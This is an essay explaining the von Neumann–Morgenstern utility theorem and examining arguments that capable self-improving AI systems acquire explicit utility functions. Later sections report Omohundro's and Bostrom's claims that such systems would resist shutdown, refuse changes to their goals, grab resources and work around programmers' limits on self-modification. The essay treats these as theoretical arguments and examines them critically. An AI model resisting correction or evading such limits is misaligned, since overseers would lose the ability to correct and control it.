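# Von Neumann's utility theory and whether reflective, broadly capable minds acquire explicit utility functions

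## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

The von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns choice under risk, where an agent knows how probable each consequence of its options is. If the agent's preferences obey four conditions, we can assign a number to every possible outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher probability-weighted average. The rule that assigns these numbers is the agent's utility function.

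Some writers conclude from the theorem that any sufficiently capable mind, especially one that can examine and rewrite itself, will end up with an explicit utility function and use it to choose its actions. Others answer that the function only describes behaviour, that capable agents need not obey the four conditions, or that a general intelligence would examine its own goals closely and might change them. Much of the disagreement depends on what the theorem proves and what it leaves open.

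### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An agent is anything that chooses: a person, a firm, an animal, a computer program. An outcome is one way things may turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. The probabilities are never negative and add up to one, and p(x) stands for the probability that lottery p gives to outcome x. A raffle ticket is a lottery in this sense, and so is a picnic on a day when it might rain. A certain outcome is also a lottery, in which that outcome has probability one.

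A coin toss can combine two lotteries, p and q, into a third. The coin lands heads with probability α, and the player gets p on heads and q on tails. The mixture, αp + (1 − α)q, gives each outcome x the probability αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x). If p gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and q gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, then mixing with α = 0.6 yields 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The theory treats a two-stage gamble and a single draw with the same final probabilities as identical. This is a substantive assumption, because a person who enjoys suspense might prefer two draws to one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether their postulates had indirectly ruled out pleasure in gambling for its own sake. They concluded that nobody could state such a pleasure within their framework without contradiction, and that accounting for it would require a much more refined psychology than economists then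 had.

A preference relation records how the agent ranks lotteries. Write p ≽ q when the agent finds p at least as good as q. If p ≽ q but not q ≽ p, the agent strictly prefers p to q, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written p ∼ q. The relation contains no numbers, and in principle one can recover it by asking the agent to choose between lotteries, pair by pair. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stressed that they assumed a person can tell which of two prospects is better, without assuming that anyone can judge by how much.

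### The four axioms

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) states the conditions in a form a computer can check, and other modern statements differ only in detail.

Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries p and q, so that p ≽ q, q ≽ p, or both. If her preferences are complete, someone with job offers from a hospital in Leeds and a school in Cork either prefers one or finds them exactly equal, in which case a slightly higher salary at either would make her prefer it. Completeness rules out the case where she cannot rank the offers, even after a small rise in one of the salaries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that people always meet this condition.

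Transitivity requires that if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. For example, a commuter who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as the car, must like the train at least as much as the car.

Continuity concerns three lotteries in order of preference. If p ≽ q ≽ r, then some probability α, from 0 to 1, makes the agent indifferent between the middle lottery and a mixture of the outer two:

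q ∼ αp + (1 − α)r.

Suppose a woman prefers dinner at a restaurant to a sandwich at home, and prefers the sandwich to a night of food poisoning. She would go out if the restaurant were perfectly safe and stay in if it were sure to make her ill. At some risk of illness between those extremes, she would be equally happy to go out or stay in.

Independence is the condition that a part common to two lotteries makes no difference to how they compare. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any α greater than 0 and at most 1,

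p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

A man who prefers coffee to tea uses a machine that breaks down three times in ten, whichever button he presses. Under the independence axiom, he should press coffee, because the buttons differ only in what happens when the machine works. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, compare the axiom to a cancellation law in algebra, since the shared term drops out of both sides.

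The same reasoning would fail for goods that a person owns together. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) gives the example of left shoes, which are worth more to someone who has matching right shoes. Only one outcome of a lottery can occur, so the outcomes cannot complement each other in this way. Independence has nonetheless drawn more criticism than the other axioms, and many people violate it in choices that the economist Maurice Allais proposed in 1952.

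### The proof for finitely many outcomes

The theorem runs as follows. A preference relation over lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number u(x) to each outcome x, such that for all lotteries p and q

p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Each sum runs over all the outcomes. Σ p(x)u(x) is the expected utility of the lottery p, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The proof is short when the number of outcomes is finite, and it constructs the utility function from the agent's preferences.

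The proof starts with a ranking of the outcomes, each taken as a certainty. Completeness and transitivity make the ranking possible, and because the list is finite, it has a best outcome, b, and a worst, w. (If outcomes tie for best or worst, any of them will do.) If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent among all lotteries, and a constant function represents its preferences. The remaining case is b ≻ w.

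If two lotteries can end only in b or w, the agent prefers the one with the greater chance of b. Suppose the first gives b with probability α, the second gives b with a smaller probability β, and each otherwise gives w. We can line up their outcomes so that both give b over a stretch of probability β, both give w over a stretch of 1 − α, and the first gives b while the second gives w over the remaining α − β. By independence, the shared stretches don't affect the preference, so the agent prefers the first lottery because it prefers b to w.

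Next take any outcome x. It lies somewhere between b and w in the ranking, so by continuity there is a probability at which the agent is indifferent between having x for certain and having that chance of b, with w otherwise. Call this probability u(x):

x ∼ u(x)b + (1 − u(x))w.

This probability is unique. If two probabilities worked, then by transitivity the agent would be indifferent between a larger and a smaller chance of b, which the previous step rules out. The best outcome gets the value 1 and the worst gets 0.

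The remaining work is substitution. Let p be any lottery over outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Take out x₁, put in its place the gamble between b and w that the agent finds exactly as good, and leave everything else alone. By independence the agent is indifferent between the lottery before the exchange and the lottery after it. Do the same with x₂, and so on down the list. Transitivity carries the indifference all the way from the original lottery to the final one, which can end only in b or w. In that final lottery the chance of b is

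p(x₁)u(x₁) + p(x₂)u(x₂) + … + p(xₙ)u(xₙ),

because each outcome x came up with probability p(x) and then turned into b with probability u(x). This is the expected utility of p.

The agent is therefore indifferent between any lottery and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes in which the chance of the best equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

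The converse, that ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms, is easier to prove. An agent that ranks lotteries by a number can compare any two of them and never ranks in a circle. The expected utility of a mixture αp + (1 − α)r is α times that of p plus (1 − α) times that of r. It changes smoothly with α, which gives continuity. When two mixtures share the same r and α, the r term is the same in both, which gives independence. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018) gives a formal proof of both directions in the proof assistant Isabelle, which checks each step of a derivation. Li formalized the construction of u and the proof of its uniqueness in another proof assistant, Lean 4.

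The average follows from how the utilities are defined. They were probabilities from the start, so the sum is the ordinary rule for the total chance of an event that can come about in several ways. The theorem's assumptions do not include the agent multiplying utilities by probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". Utility in this sense is defined by the construction, and is not a quantity of satisfaction that existed beforehand and that the theorem then shows agents to be averaging.

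### A worked example

Take three holidays, as Li does: a week in Paris (A), which the agent likes best, a week in Rome (B), and a week in a remote village (C), which it likes least. Suppose the agent is indifferent between Rome for certain and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of Paris and a 0.3 chance of the village. Set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Then

u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

A travel company now runs two prize draws that the agent has never seen before.

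| | Paris (A) | Rome (B) | Village (C) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red draw | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 |
| Blue draw | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66 |

The agent chooses the blue draw, even though the red draw offers five times the chance of Paris. Replacing each chance of Rome with a 0.7 chance of Paris and a 0.3 chance of the village confirms this, because the red draw then gives a 64 per cent chance of Paris and the blue draw gives 66 per cent, with the village as the only other outcome.

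The agent's one answer about Rome therefore determines its choice between two lotteries it had not yet considered, and between any other two lotteries over the same holidays. If the agent gave the 0.7 answer and then picked the red draw, it would either have changed its mind in the meantime or have broken one of the axioms. The choice is sensitive to the number, since the agent would prefer the red draw if u(B) were below two thirds.

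### Scale and zero

The choice of 1 for Paris and 0 for the village was arbitrary, and so one may ask how much of a utility function is convention. Suppose that another function, v, also represents the agent's preferences. The agent is indifferent between x and a chance u(x) of b with w otherwise, so v has to give both the same expected value:

v(x) = u(x)v(b) + (1 − u(x))v(w).

If we write k for v(b) − v(w) and c for v(w), the equation becomes v(x) = k·u(x) + c. The factor k is positive because the agent prefers b to w. Any function that represents the same preferences is therefore u multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant. Conversely, multiplying u by a positive factor and adding a constant changes every lottery's expected utility in the same way, which preserves the ranking.

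With k = 4 and c = 1, the holidays have the values 5, 3.8 and 1. The red draw scores 3.56 and the blue draw 3.64, so the agent still takes the blue. Squaring the original values gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the holidays in the same order, but the red draw then scores about 0.60 and the blue about 0.49, which would lead us to predict, wrongly, that the agent takes the red. Every permissible change of scale preserves the ratios between differences in value. The difference between Rome and Paris is three sevenths of the difference between the village and Rome, both on the original scale (0.3 against 0.7) and on the new one (1.2 against 2.8).

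Von Neumann and Morgenstern explained the point by comparing utility to temperature. When people knew only that one body felt warmer than another, any numbering that kept the order was as good as any other. The gas thermometer narrowed the choice to scales that differ only in their unit and zero, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and thermodynamics later supplied an absolute zero. Similarly, preferences between outcomes that are certain give only an order, while preferences between lotteries narrow the choice to utility scales that differ only in their unit and zero. Nothing has yet supplied an absolute zero for utility.

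A utility of 0 therefore does not mean that the agent is neutral about an outcome. The village has utility 0 in the example because it is the worst of three holidays. With c = −0.5 its utility would be negative, but the agent would like it no less. It also makes no sense to call one outcome twice as good as another. Comparisons between agents fail for the same reason. If Ann's function runs from 0 to 1 and Ben's from 0 to 100, the numbers don't show who cares more, since multiplying Ann's by a thousand would describe her preferences equally well. The sum of their utilities can favour Ann's wishes or Ben's depending on the choice of scales. Von Neumann and Morgenstern confined their claims to the utilities of a single person. Anyone who wants to add utilities across people or machines needs a further principle for matching the scales.

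Writers also disagree about what utility differences measure within one agent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and offered him a choice between a cup of coffee and an even chance of tea or milk. If he takes the coffee, they said, the difference between coffee and milk exceeds that between tea and coffee. Fishburn and Wakker report that later authors divided over whether such differences capture strength of preference, which economists had long hoped to measure, or a new kind of utility that concerns only risk. HET Website's *The Early Debates* records that Baumol called it a "cardinal utility which is ordinal" in 1958. The ratios of differences are informative, but all of that information comes from rankings. Li also calls utility ordinal, which is accurate about where the numbers come from but can mislead readers about how they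 can be used, as the squared holidays show. The theorem requires no assumption about strength of feeling; its utility differences express the odds at which the agent would exchange one prospect for another.

### Diminishing returns and several aims

In the theorem, u can take any shape and an outcome can have any number of features. Maximising expected utility therefore does not have to mean pursuing as much as possible of one thing, though people sometimes take it that way.

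Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave a way to measure diminishing returns. A person chooses between one unit of a good for certain and a gamble that gives two units with probability α and nothing otherwise. The method is to find the α at which he has no preference between them. If α is 0.8 for loaves of bread, and having no bread counts as zero utility, then one loaf has 0.8 of the utility of two, so the first loaf adds four times as much utility as the second.

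A person can maximise expected utility without maximising expected wealth. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that utility grows as the logarithm of a person's wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Someone with this utility function would value an even chance of ending up with £10,000 or £40,000 at exactly £20,000, which is one doubling above the lower figure and one below the higher. The gamble would leave her with £25,000 on average, but she would prefer a certain £21,000, giving up £4,000 of average wealth. Economists define risk aversion by this flattening of the utility curve as wealth grows.

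One utility function can combine several aims because it assigns utility to whole outcomes. Suppose a job applicant's utility is the square root of the salary in thousands of pounds plus the number of free evenings in a week. A post at £100,000 with one free evening scores 10 + 1 = 11, and a post at £64,000 with four free evenings scores 8 + 4 = 12, so she takes the lower salary. If the better-paid post offered £144,000, it would score 13 and she would take it instead. Further terms could stand for her children's schooling or the welfare of strangers, and both selfish and selfless preferences can satisfy the axioms.

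Continuity puts one limit on an agent's aims. For any aim, the agent must be willing to accept a small enough risk to it for the sake of something else. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an agent for which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs all ordinary gains. Let p and q be two safe prospects, with p preferred to q. Once p carries any risk of the disaster, the agent prefers q. No level of risk makes it indifferent between the two, so continuity fails and no single number per outcome can represent its preferences.

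Such an agent needs two numbers for each outcome, one for the disaster and one for everything else. The second number matters only when lotteries tie on the first, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. Hausner proved in 1954 that a ranked list of such numbers can represent the preferences of any agent that obeys the other three axioms. An agent with an absolute prohibition may therefore obey those three axioms and still have no utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

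### How the theorem reached its present form

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted numerical utilities for their theory of games. Players in that theory sometimes choose their moves at random, and assessing a random move requires comparing lotteries. In the first edition of 1944, they stated the axioms, discussed their meaning and promised to publish the proof in a journal, but it appeared instead as an appendix to the second edition in 1947. According to Fishburn and Wakker, the expected-utility result is already recognisable in work on generalised averages that Nagumo and Kolmogorov published in 1930.

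Unlike the modern list of axioms, the book's list does not include independence, even in the third edition of 1953. Fishburn and Wakker describe the confusion this caused. Independence is missing because von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed "utilities", abstract entities that can be read as classes of lotteries among which the agent is indifferent, rather than individual lotteries. Mixing whole classes makes sense only if it never matters which member of a class one picks, and that is already a form of independence. Similarly, adding masses in physics is meaningful because one can replace a body with another of equal mass without changing the total. Experiment has confirmed this for masses, whereas the corresponding claim about preferences is an assumption about the agent.

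Norman Dalkey recognized this in a little-read 1949 paper. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the independence axiom in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and Edmond Malinvaud explained in 1952 how the book had implicitly contained it. The most popular version today is Jensen's from 1967, which states independence for strict preferences. Bleichrodt et al. call the 1944 axiomatization incomplete, whereas Fishburn and Wakker stress that the book's analysis is mathematically correct. Both judgments seem right, because the conclusion follows for the book's abstract utilities, but someone who starts from actual lotteries needs a premise that the book never states.

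The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are already given. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted them as long-run frequencies, and noted in a footnote that one could axiomatize probability and preference together. The statistician Leonard Savage did so in 1954, deriving both a utility function and the agent's probabilities for events from the agent's choices among acts with uncertain outcomes.

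### Describing an agent and looking inside it

The theorem requires only that an agent's preferences be orderly. It proves that such an agent has an as-if utility function, which correctly describes the agent's choices whether or not anything inside the agent computes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not assume that people have explicit utilities in mind. They granted that the common individual does not measure his utilities exactly and conducts his affairs "in a sphere of considerable haziness", as he does with light, heat and muscular effort.

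An explicit utility function is a component inside an agent that scores outcomes and that the agent consults when it chooses. For example, two machines could choose between prize draws for holidays. The first stores utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for three holidays, with Rome at 0.7, and enters the draw with the higher expected utility. The second looks up its choice in a long table of pairs of draws, which an engineer filled in by copying the first machine's choices. The two machines choose alike on every pair in the table, and the same as-if utility function describes both, but only the first has an explicit one. If the engineer lowers its 0.7 to 0.6, every close choice that involves Rome may change at once, whereas changing an entry in the table changes only the choice for that pair. A record of choices between pairs in the table would not reveal which machine made them. To find out, one has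 to inspect the mechanism, or alter it and observe what happens.

Whether an agent knows and endorses its utility function is another separate question. A traditional chess program scores positions with a formula but cannot evaluate the formula itself. A smoker's choices may fit a function that ranks the next cigarette above a small gain in health, and a smoker who notices this may wish their choices were different. A contented smoker and a regretful one can make the same choices, in which case they have the same as-if utility function. Reflection on values is an agent's examination of its own goals, which may lead it to clarify, keep or change them.

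The theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function describes them. It does not prove that a component inside the agent computes this function, or that the agent knows and endorses it. If an axiom fails, no utility function reproduces all of the agent's preferences among lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also placed all outcomes at one standard moment, and their proof takes the agent's preferences as given. The claim that capable minds come to have utility functions is about how preferences change as an agent learns or rebuilds itself, so it needs premises about that process which the theorem does not contain.

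## The case that capable agents come to hold explicit utility functions

Two arguments support the view that capable minds come to hold utility functions, and writers often treat them as one. The first is that inconsistent preferences cause an agent losses, so a highly capable agent will choose as if it had a utility function. The second is that an agent able to rewrite its own program will state its goals as an explicit utility function and protect it. The arguments need different premises, and only the second concerns a utility function represented inside the agent. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro drew on both. His *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture that comes from von Neumann's work on economics.

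### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A). But the agent might not care whether its preferences can be represented this way. The argument from loss is therefore meant to show that the agent does badly by its own standards.

Suppose the agent starts with A and £1 in pennies, and a trader charges one penny for each exchange. The agent will pay a penny for an option it likes better.

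| | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | £1.00 |
| First trade | A and 1p | C | 99p |
| Second trade | C and 1p | B | 98p |
| Third trade | B and 1p | A | 97p |

The agent has A again but is 3p poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will make the same trades again, and after 33 rounds it has A and one penny. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it started with.

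Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A diner prefers pineapple to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. She pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then swaps that for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. She has mushroom again and one penny less, so a fee on a single swap is enough to leave her worse off. The penny can stand for time or anything else she could have used. Such preferences can also cause a loss without a trader. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles until the fuel runs out.

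Yudkowsky calls the diner's behaviour a dominated strategy because another strategy open to her, keeping her slice and her penny, does strictly better. An agent is coherent in this sense if its preferences never lead it into such a loss. The diner would have kept her penny under any of the six strict rankings of the three toppings. Coherence therefore limits how her preferences fit together but does not determine which pizza she prefers.

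### From consistent trades to expected utility

A ranking is enough to avoid circular preferences, but Yudkowsky uses trade-offs to get numbers. In his example, a hospital administrator called Robert has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert funds the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved 30. Once he has made every such improvement, his choices fit a single price for a life. He funds whatever costs less than that per life and rejects whatever costs more, except in some cases where a large project does not fit the remaining budget.

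Similar reasoning applies to an agent that wants several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She gave four apples for each orange and got back two apples for one and three for the other, which leaves her with 5 apples and 1 orange. However much she likes oranges, she would have had three more apples if she had refused every trade.

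Expected utility also needs probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took them as given, whereas Yudkowsky argues that avoiding dominated strategies forces an agent to weight outcomes by numbers that behave like probabilities. Suppose someone gives heads a weight of 0.6 and tails 0.7. She values a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 apples, so she will swap one apple for it and be certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If her weights summed to only 0.9, she would value a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and refuse to swap one apple for them.

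For the independence axiom he uses a version of Allais's problem. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most people also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the preference for the certain million requires

u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m),

and the preference for the 45 per cent chance requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m), which is the same inequality the other way round. The 50 and 45 per cent gambles are the original choice with a coin toss in front of it.

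Yudkowsky builds a money pump from the conflict. A switch selects either a certain $1 million or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and it starts at the certain million. A coin toss will then decide whether the player gets what the switch selects or gets nothing. Before the toss, she prefers a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch. If she wins the toss, she faces the original choice, prefers the certain million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her two pennies if she won the toss and one if she lost. She makes the second payment only if she decides afresh after the toss instead of sticking to her plan.

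Yudkowsky acknowledges that none of these demonstrations is a proof. For the full result he cites the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which he admits he cannot reduce to a simple example. He also says that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, so a powerful AI might still make circular choices that people are not clever enough to notice. By default, he expects a sufficiently advanced AI to look to us as if it had, at least approximately, probabilities and a utility function.

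In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Bales draws from Omohundro and Yudkowsky an argument that we should expect artificial general intelligences to behave as if maximising expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* lays out two premises. The first is that an agent we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced agents will not follow such strategies. The essay disputes the first premise, chiefly because agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. The second premise also needs support, because it assumes that something removes the losses from these strategies as agents improve.

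### How losses could change a system

A theorem about losses does not by itself change any machine. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three routes by which the losses could do so:

1. The agent notices what its preferences cost it and reforms them.
2. Its makers, or a training process that selects for success, favour more coherent versions.
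3. Coherent agents win out over incoherent ones in competition.

None of these routes requires anyone to know the theorem. A firm that repeatedly sells its own stock and buys it back at a higher price will do worse than a firm that doesn't, even if neither has heard of transitivity.

Grace's argument relies mainly on self-reform. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week and upgrades it to one at $7 that adds morning classes. It then saves $1 a week by agreeing that the user will come only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, which is $1 more than at the start, and cannot attend the morning classes. One objection is that every behaviour maximises some utility, because an observer could always invent a preference that it satisfies. Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences the program actually has. If it prefers the user to have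 money and is giving money away for nothing, it has a reason to change its behaviour.

Grace expects reform to leave an agent much as it was, with fewer conflicts. An agent that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on a price of exactly twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire. The reformed agent will also waste less effort, just as a company that keeps to one plan gets more done than one that rotates through three chief executives with different plans. She therefore guesses that coherence will tend to make agents more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

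Omohundro argues that self-reform might go further than competition because economic rivals and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that someone is exploiting now. A system that examines its own structure can look for every weakness that anyone might exploit later, and remove those it can repair without using too many resources. He says the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

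The size of the pressure is much less clear. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists what an agent needs before it will reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, which may be a relation among many preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to deserve attention. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing the money was fine because each trade was good. Finally, it must be able to alter its own preferences. An agent that loses 3p a circuit to a trader who exploits it once a year has little reason to redesign itself.

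Humans remain incoherent about Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years, which Grace takes as a sign that the pressure toward coherence may be weak. She adds that computers have quickly learned things that took human evolution and culture a very long time, so the human case is weak evidence about machines. The pressure also applies only to things with preferences that their own choices can thwart. She concludes that an incentive toward coherence exists but may often be too weak to matter.

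Even if the pressure were strong, it would act on the agent's choices and not directly on how the agent produces them. Yudkowsky makes this point about Robert. Suppose Robert accepts every project below $500,000 a life and rejects every project above $600,000, with none on offer in between. His choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000, and he may never have thought of any figure. He may find it indecent to price a life, and just rearrange the budget until he finds no way to save more people. The argument from loss therefore supports at most the claim that an agent will choose as if it had a utility function.

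### Why a self-improving system would write its goals down

Omohundro's other argument is about the agent's internal workings. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claims that without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist attempts to turn it off and would take resources without regard for people's safety. He attributes this behaviour to the nature of goal-driven systems, not to anything the programmers put in at the start. In the lecture, he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, whatever the goal is, and whether the system is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

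A sufficiently powerful system of this kind can change its own software, and each change affects everything it does afterwards. A faster algorithm will keep helping it, but a mistake that alters its goals will make it work towards something else for the rest of its existence. The system therefore has reason to study its own design closely before modifying anything.

At this stage the system's goals may be implicit in an algorithm, with no single part specifying them. The system can foresee that later versions of itself will make further modifications. In a passage from his paper quoted at the start of *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, Omohundro argues that such modifications are unlikely to preserve goals that are only implicit in the structure of a complex program. He concludes that the system will want to reflect on its goals and make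 them explicit.

Suppose a hospital's mail-sorting program handles urgent letters first only because it opens red envelopes first, and urgent letters happen to come in red envelopes. Its code does not mention urgency. An engineer could make it faster by having it open envelopes in order of size. Speed tests would show an improvement, but urgent letters would wait in the pile. To recognise the redesign as a mistake, the engineer needs a statement of what the sorting was for. A system that redesigns itself needs such a statement each time it makes a revision.

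The statement takes the form of a utility function because goals conflict. If the robot wants to play both chess and checkers, it needs to weight the two goals, not just list them, to decide which game to play this afternoon or how much chess to give up for a better game of checkers. Omohundro borrows from the argument from loss here, since he holds that any agent that does not choose as if it had such weights is open to exploitation. The system therefore has reason to write down its goals to avoid losing them in a redesign, and to express them as numbers to avoid being exploited.

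Omohundro does not expect programmers to prevent self-modification for long. They might deny a system access to its machine code, or give it an aversion to altering itself. He thinks a capable system would look for a way around either measure. It could build a second program to do what it cannot do itself, or add a layer of software on top of its existing code and modify only that layer.

### Protecting the goals

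Once a system has an explicit utility function, it will usually try to keep it, because it judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess a year, and an engineer proposes to make it value checkers equally. It would then play 600 games of chess and 500 of checkers. The new version would value all 1,100 games, but the present robot values only chess, so it compares 600 with 1,000 and refuses. Omohundro gives a more alarming case, in which an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to adopt the goal of burning books. The agent would then work against what it now values.

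The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this reasoning a general form in 2012, under the name goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Bostrom limited the claim to final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, because any sensible agent drops a means when it finds a better one. He counted goal preservation among the intermediate aims that agents with very different final goals would share. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes his caution that being able to predict such aims does not mean we can predict the specific actions an agent would take to pursue them.

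Omohundro lists three exceptions. First, an agent's utility function might refer to itself. If, for example, it rewards the agent for every moment in which the stored function has the value zero, the agent would do best by overwriting the function. Second, if storing the function takes up a lot of memory, an agent might delete parts it expects never to use. The third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, concerns conflict with other agents. An agent that comes to value revenge for its own sake, and can prove this to its rivals, may deter an attack. Since the change has to be genuine to deter anyone, the agent will still value revenge after the danger has passed.

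Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds cases in which agents change their utility functions under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A defeated military system might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones rather than be completely destroyed. These agents change their functions because refusing would serve their current goals less well. The cases are exceptions, since the same calculation usually leads agents to keep their goals.

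What the function refers to also matters. A chess robot might keep a register of the games it has won. If its utility is the number in the register, it can stop playing and increase the number directly. Omohundro compares this to rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and refused food. A function that refers to the games actually won does not have this problem. So an agent making its goals explicit has to decide whether it wanted the wins or the number, and its behaviour may fit both as long as the register is accurate.

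### What the full conclusion needs

Omohundro assumes that the system has goals definite enough to write down, but the agent with the cyclic preferences lacks such goals. It could break the cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences, which would give the ranking A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Nothing in its present preferences favours any of these rankings over the others, so adopting one would mean choosing what to want, and the reason for preserving existing goals does not determine which to choose. Grace likewise doubts that there is a well-defined right way for an agent to correct incoherent preferences. Reflection might also change an agent's final goals, in which case the function it writes down would not record the goals it started with.

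Participants in the LessWrong discussion made the related point that a program that happens to make intelligent decisions, without an architecture built around goals, has no evident reason to stabilise its goals. One observed that the reasoning holds for the system it postulates, but that neither people nor existing programs are built that way. Another pointed out that chess programs play better than any human and do nothing Omohundro predicted. Others replied that a chess program represents only the board, and that the prediction is about general intelligences that can model themselves and the world. This reply seems right, but it limits the claim to systems with a fairly detailed model of their own workings.

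A stronger defence in the same discussion is that an agent steering the future toward its goals also steers its own future design, so it will tend to build successors that share those goals. But a successor can share goals that no one has stated. A participant compared this to constructing a composite number without listing its factors. Adding 40 and 51 gives 91, which is 7 × 13, but one can do the sum without thinking of 7 or 13. The defender agreed that the goals need not be explicit, as long as the successor's are close enough to the original's.

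A self-improving system could therefore try other methods, such as copying the part that drives its choices and rebuilding everything else, or running the old and new versions side by side and rejecting the new one wherever they choose differently. These methods work best when both versions face similar situations. A version with new abilities will face choices that its predecessor never did, and the old behaviour is a poor guide to those. Omohundro's argument is strongest here, because a statement of the goal can apply where there are no past choices to copy.

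An agent may also be able to modify its program without being able to read it. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes a hypothetical AI made of neural networks that act on a picture of the world built by other networks, where nobody can really read off the preferences. Such an agent could adjust its own connections, or train a replacement, without finding a place where its goals are stored. It would have the motive Omohundro describes but no way to act on it.

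Memory limits help extend the argument from loss to an agent's internal workings. An agent that chooses consistently has to produce its choices somehow, and a table of choices soon becomes too large to store. With ten outcomes and probabilities in steps of a tenth, there are 92,378 lotteries and more than four billion pairs of them. A utility function covers them all with ten numbers and a rule for combining them with the probabilities. Any agent with limited memory therefore has reason to compute its preferences from something much smaller than a table. This need not be a separate component that scores outcomes, since a network may spread the computation over parts that also do other work.

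To conclude that a capable, self-improving agent will hold an explicit utility function, one would need to show all of the following:

1. The agent has preferences about outcomes, and its inconsistencies cost it more than repairing them would.
2. The repair goes far enough to satisfy all four axioms, and does not stop at the losses the agent actually meets.
3. Where its preferences conflict or run out, the agent has a way to settle what it wants.
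4. The agent can find and understand whatever in it produces its goals, and can rewrite it.
5. A component that scores outcomes would preserve and serve those goals better than any other arrangement the agent could afford, and the agent would go on consulting it.

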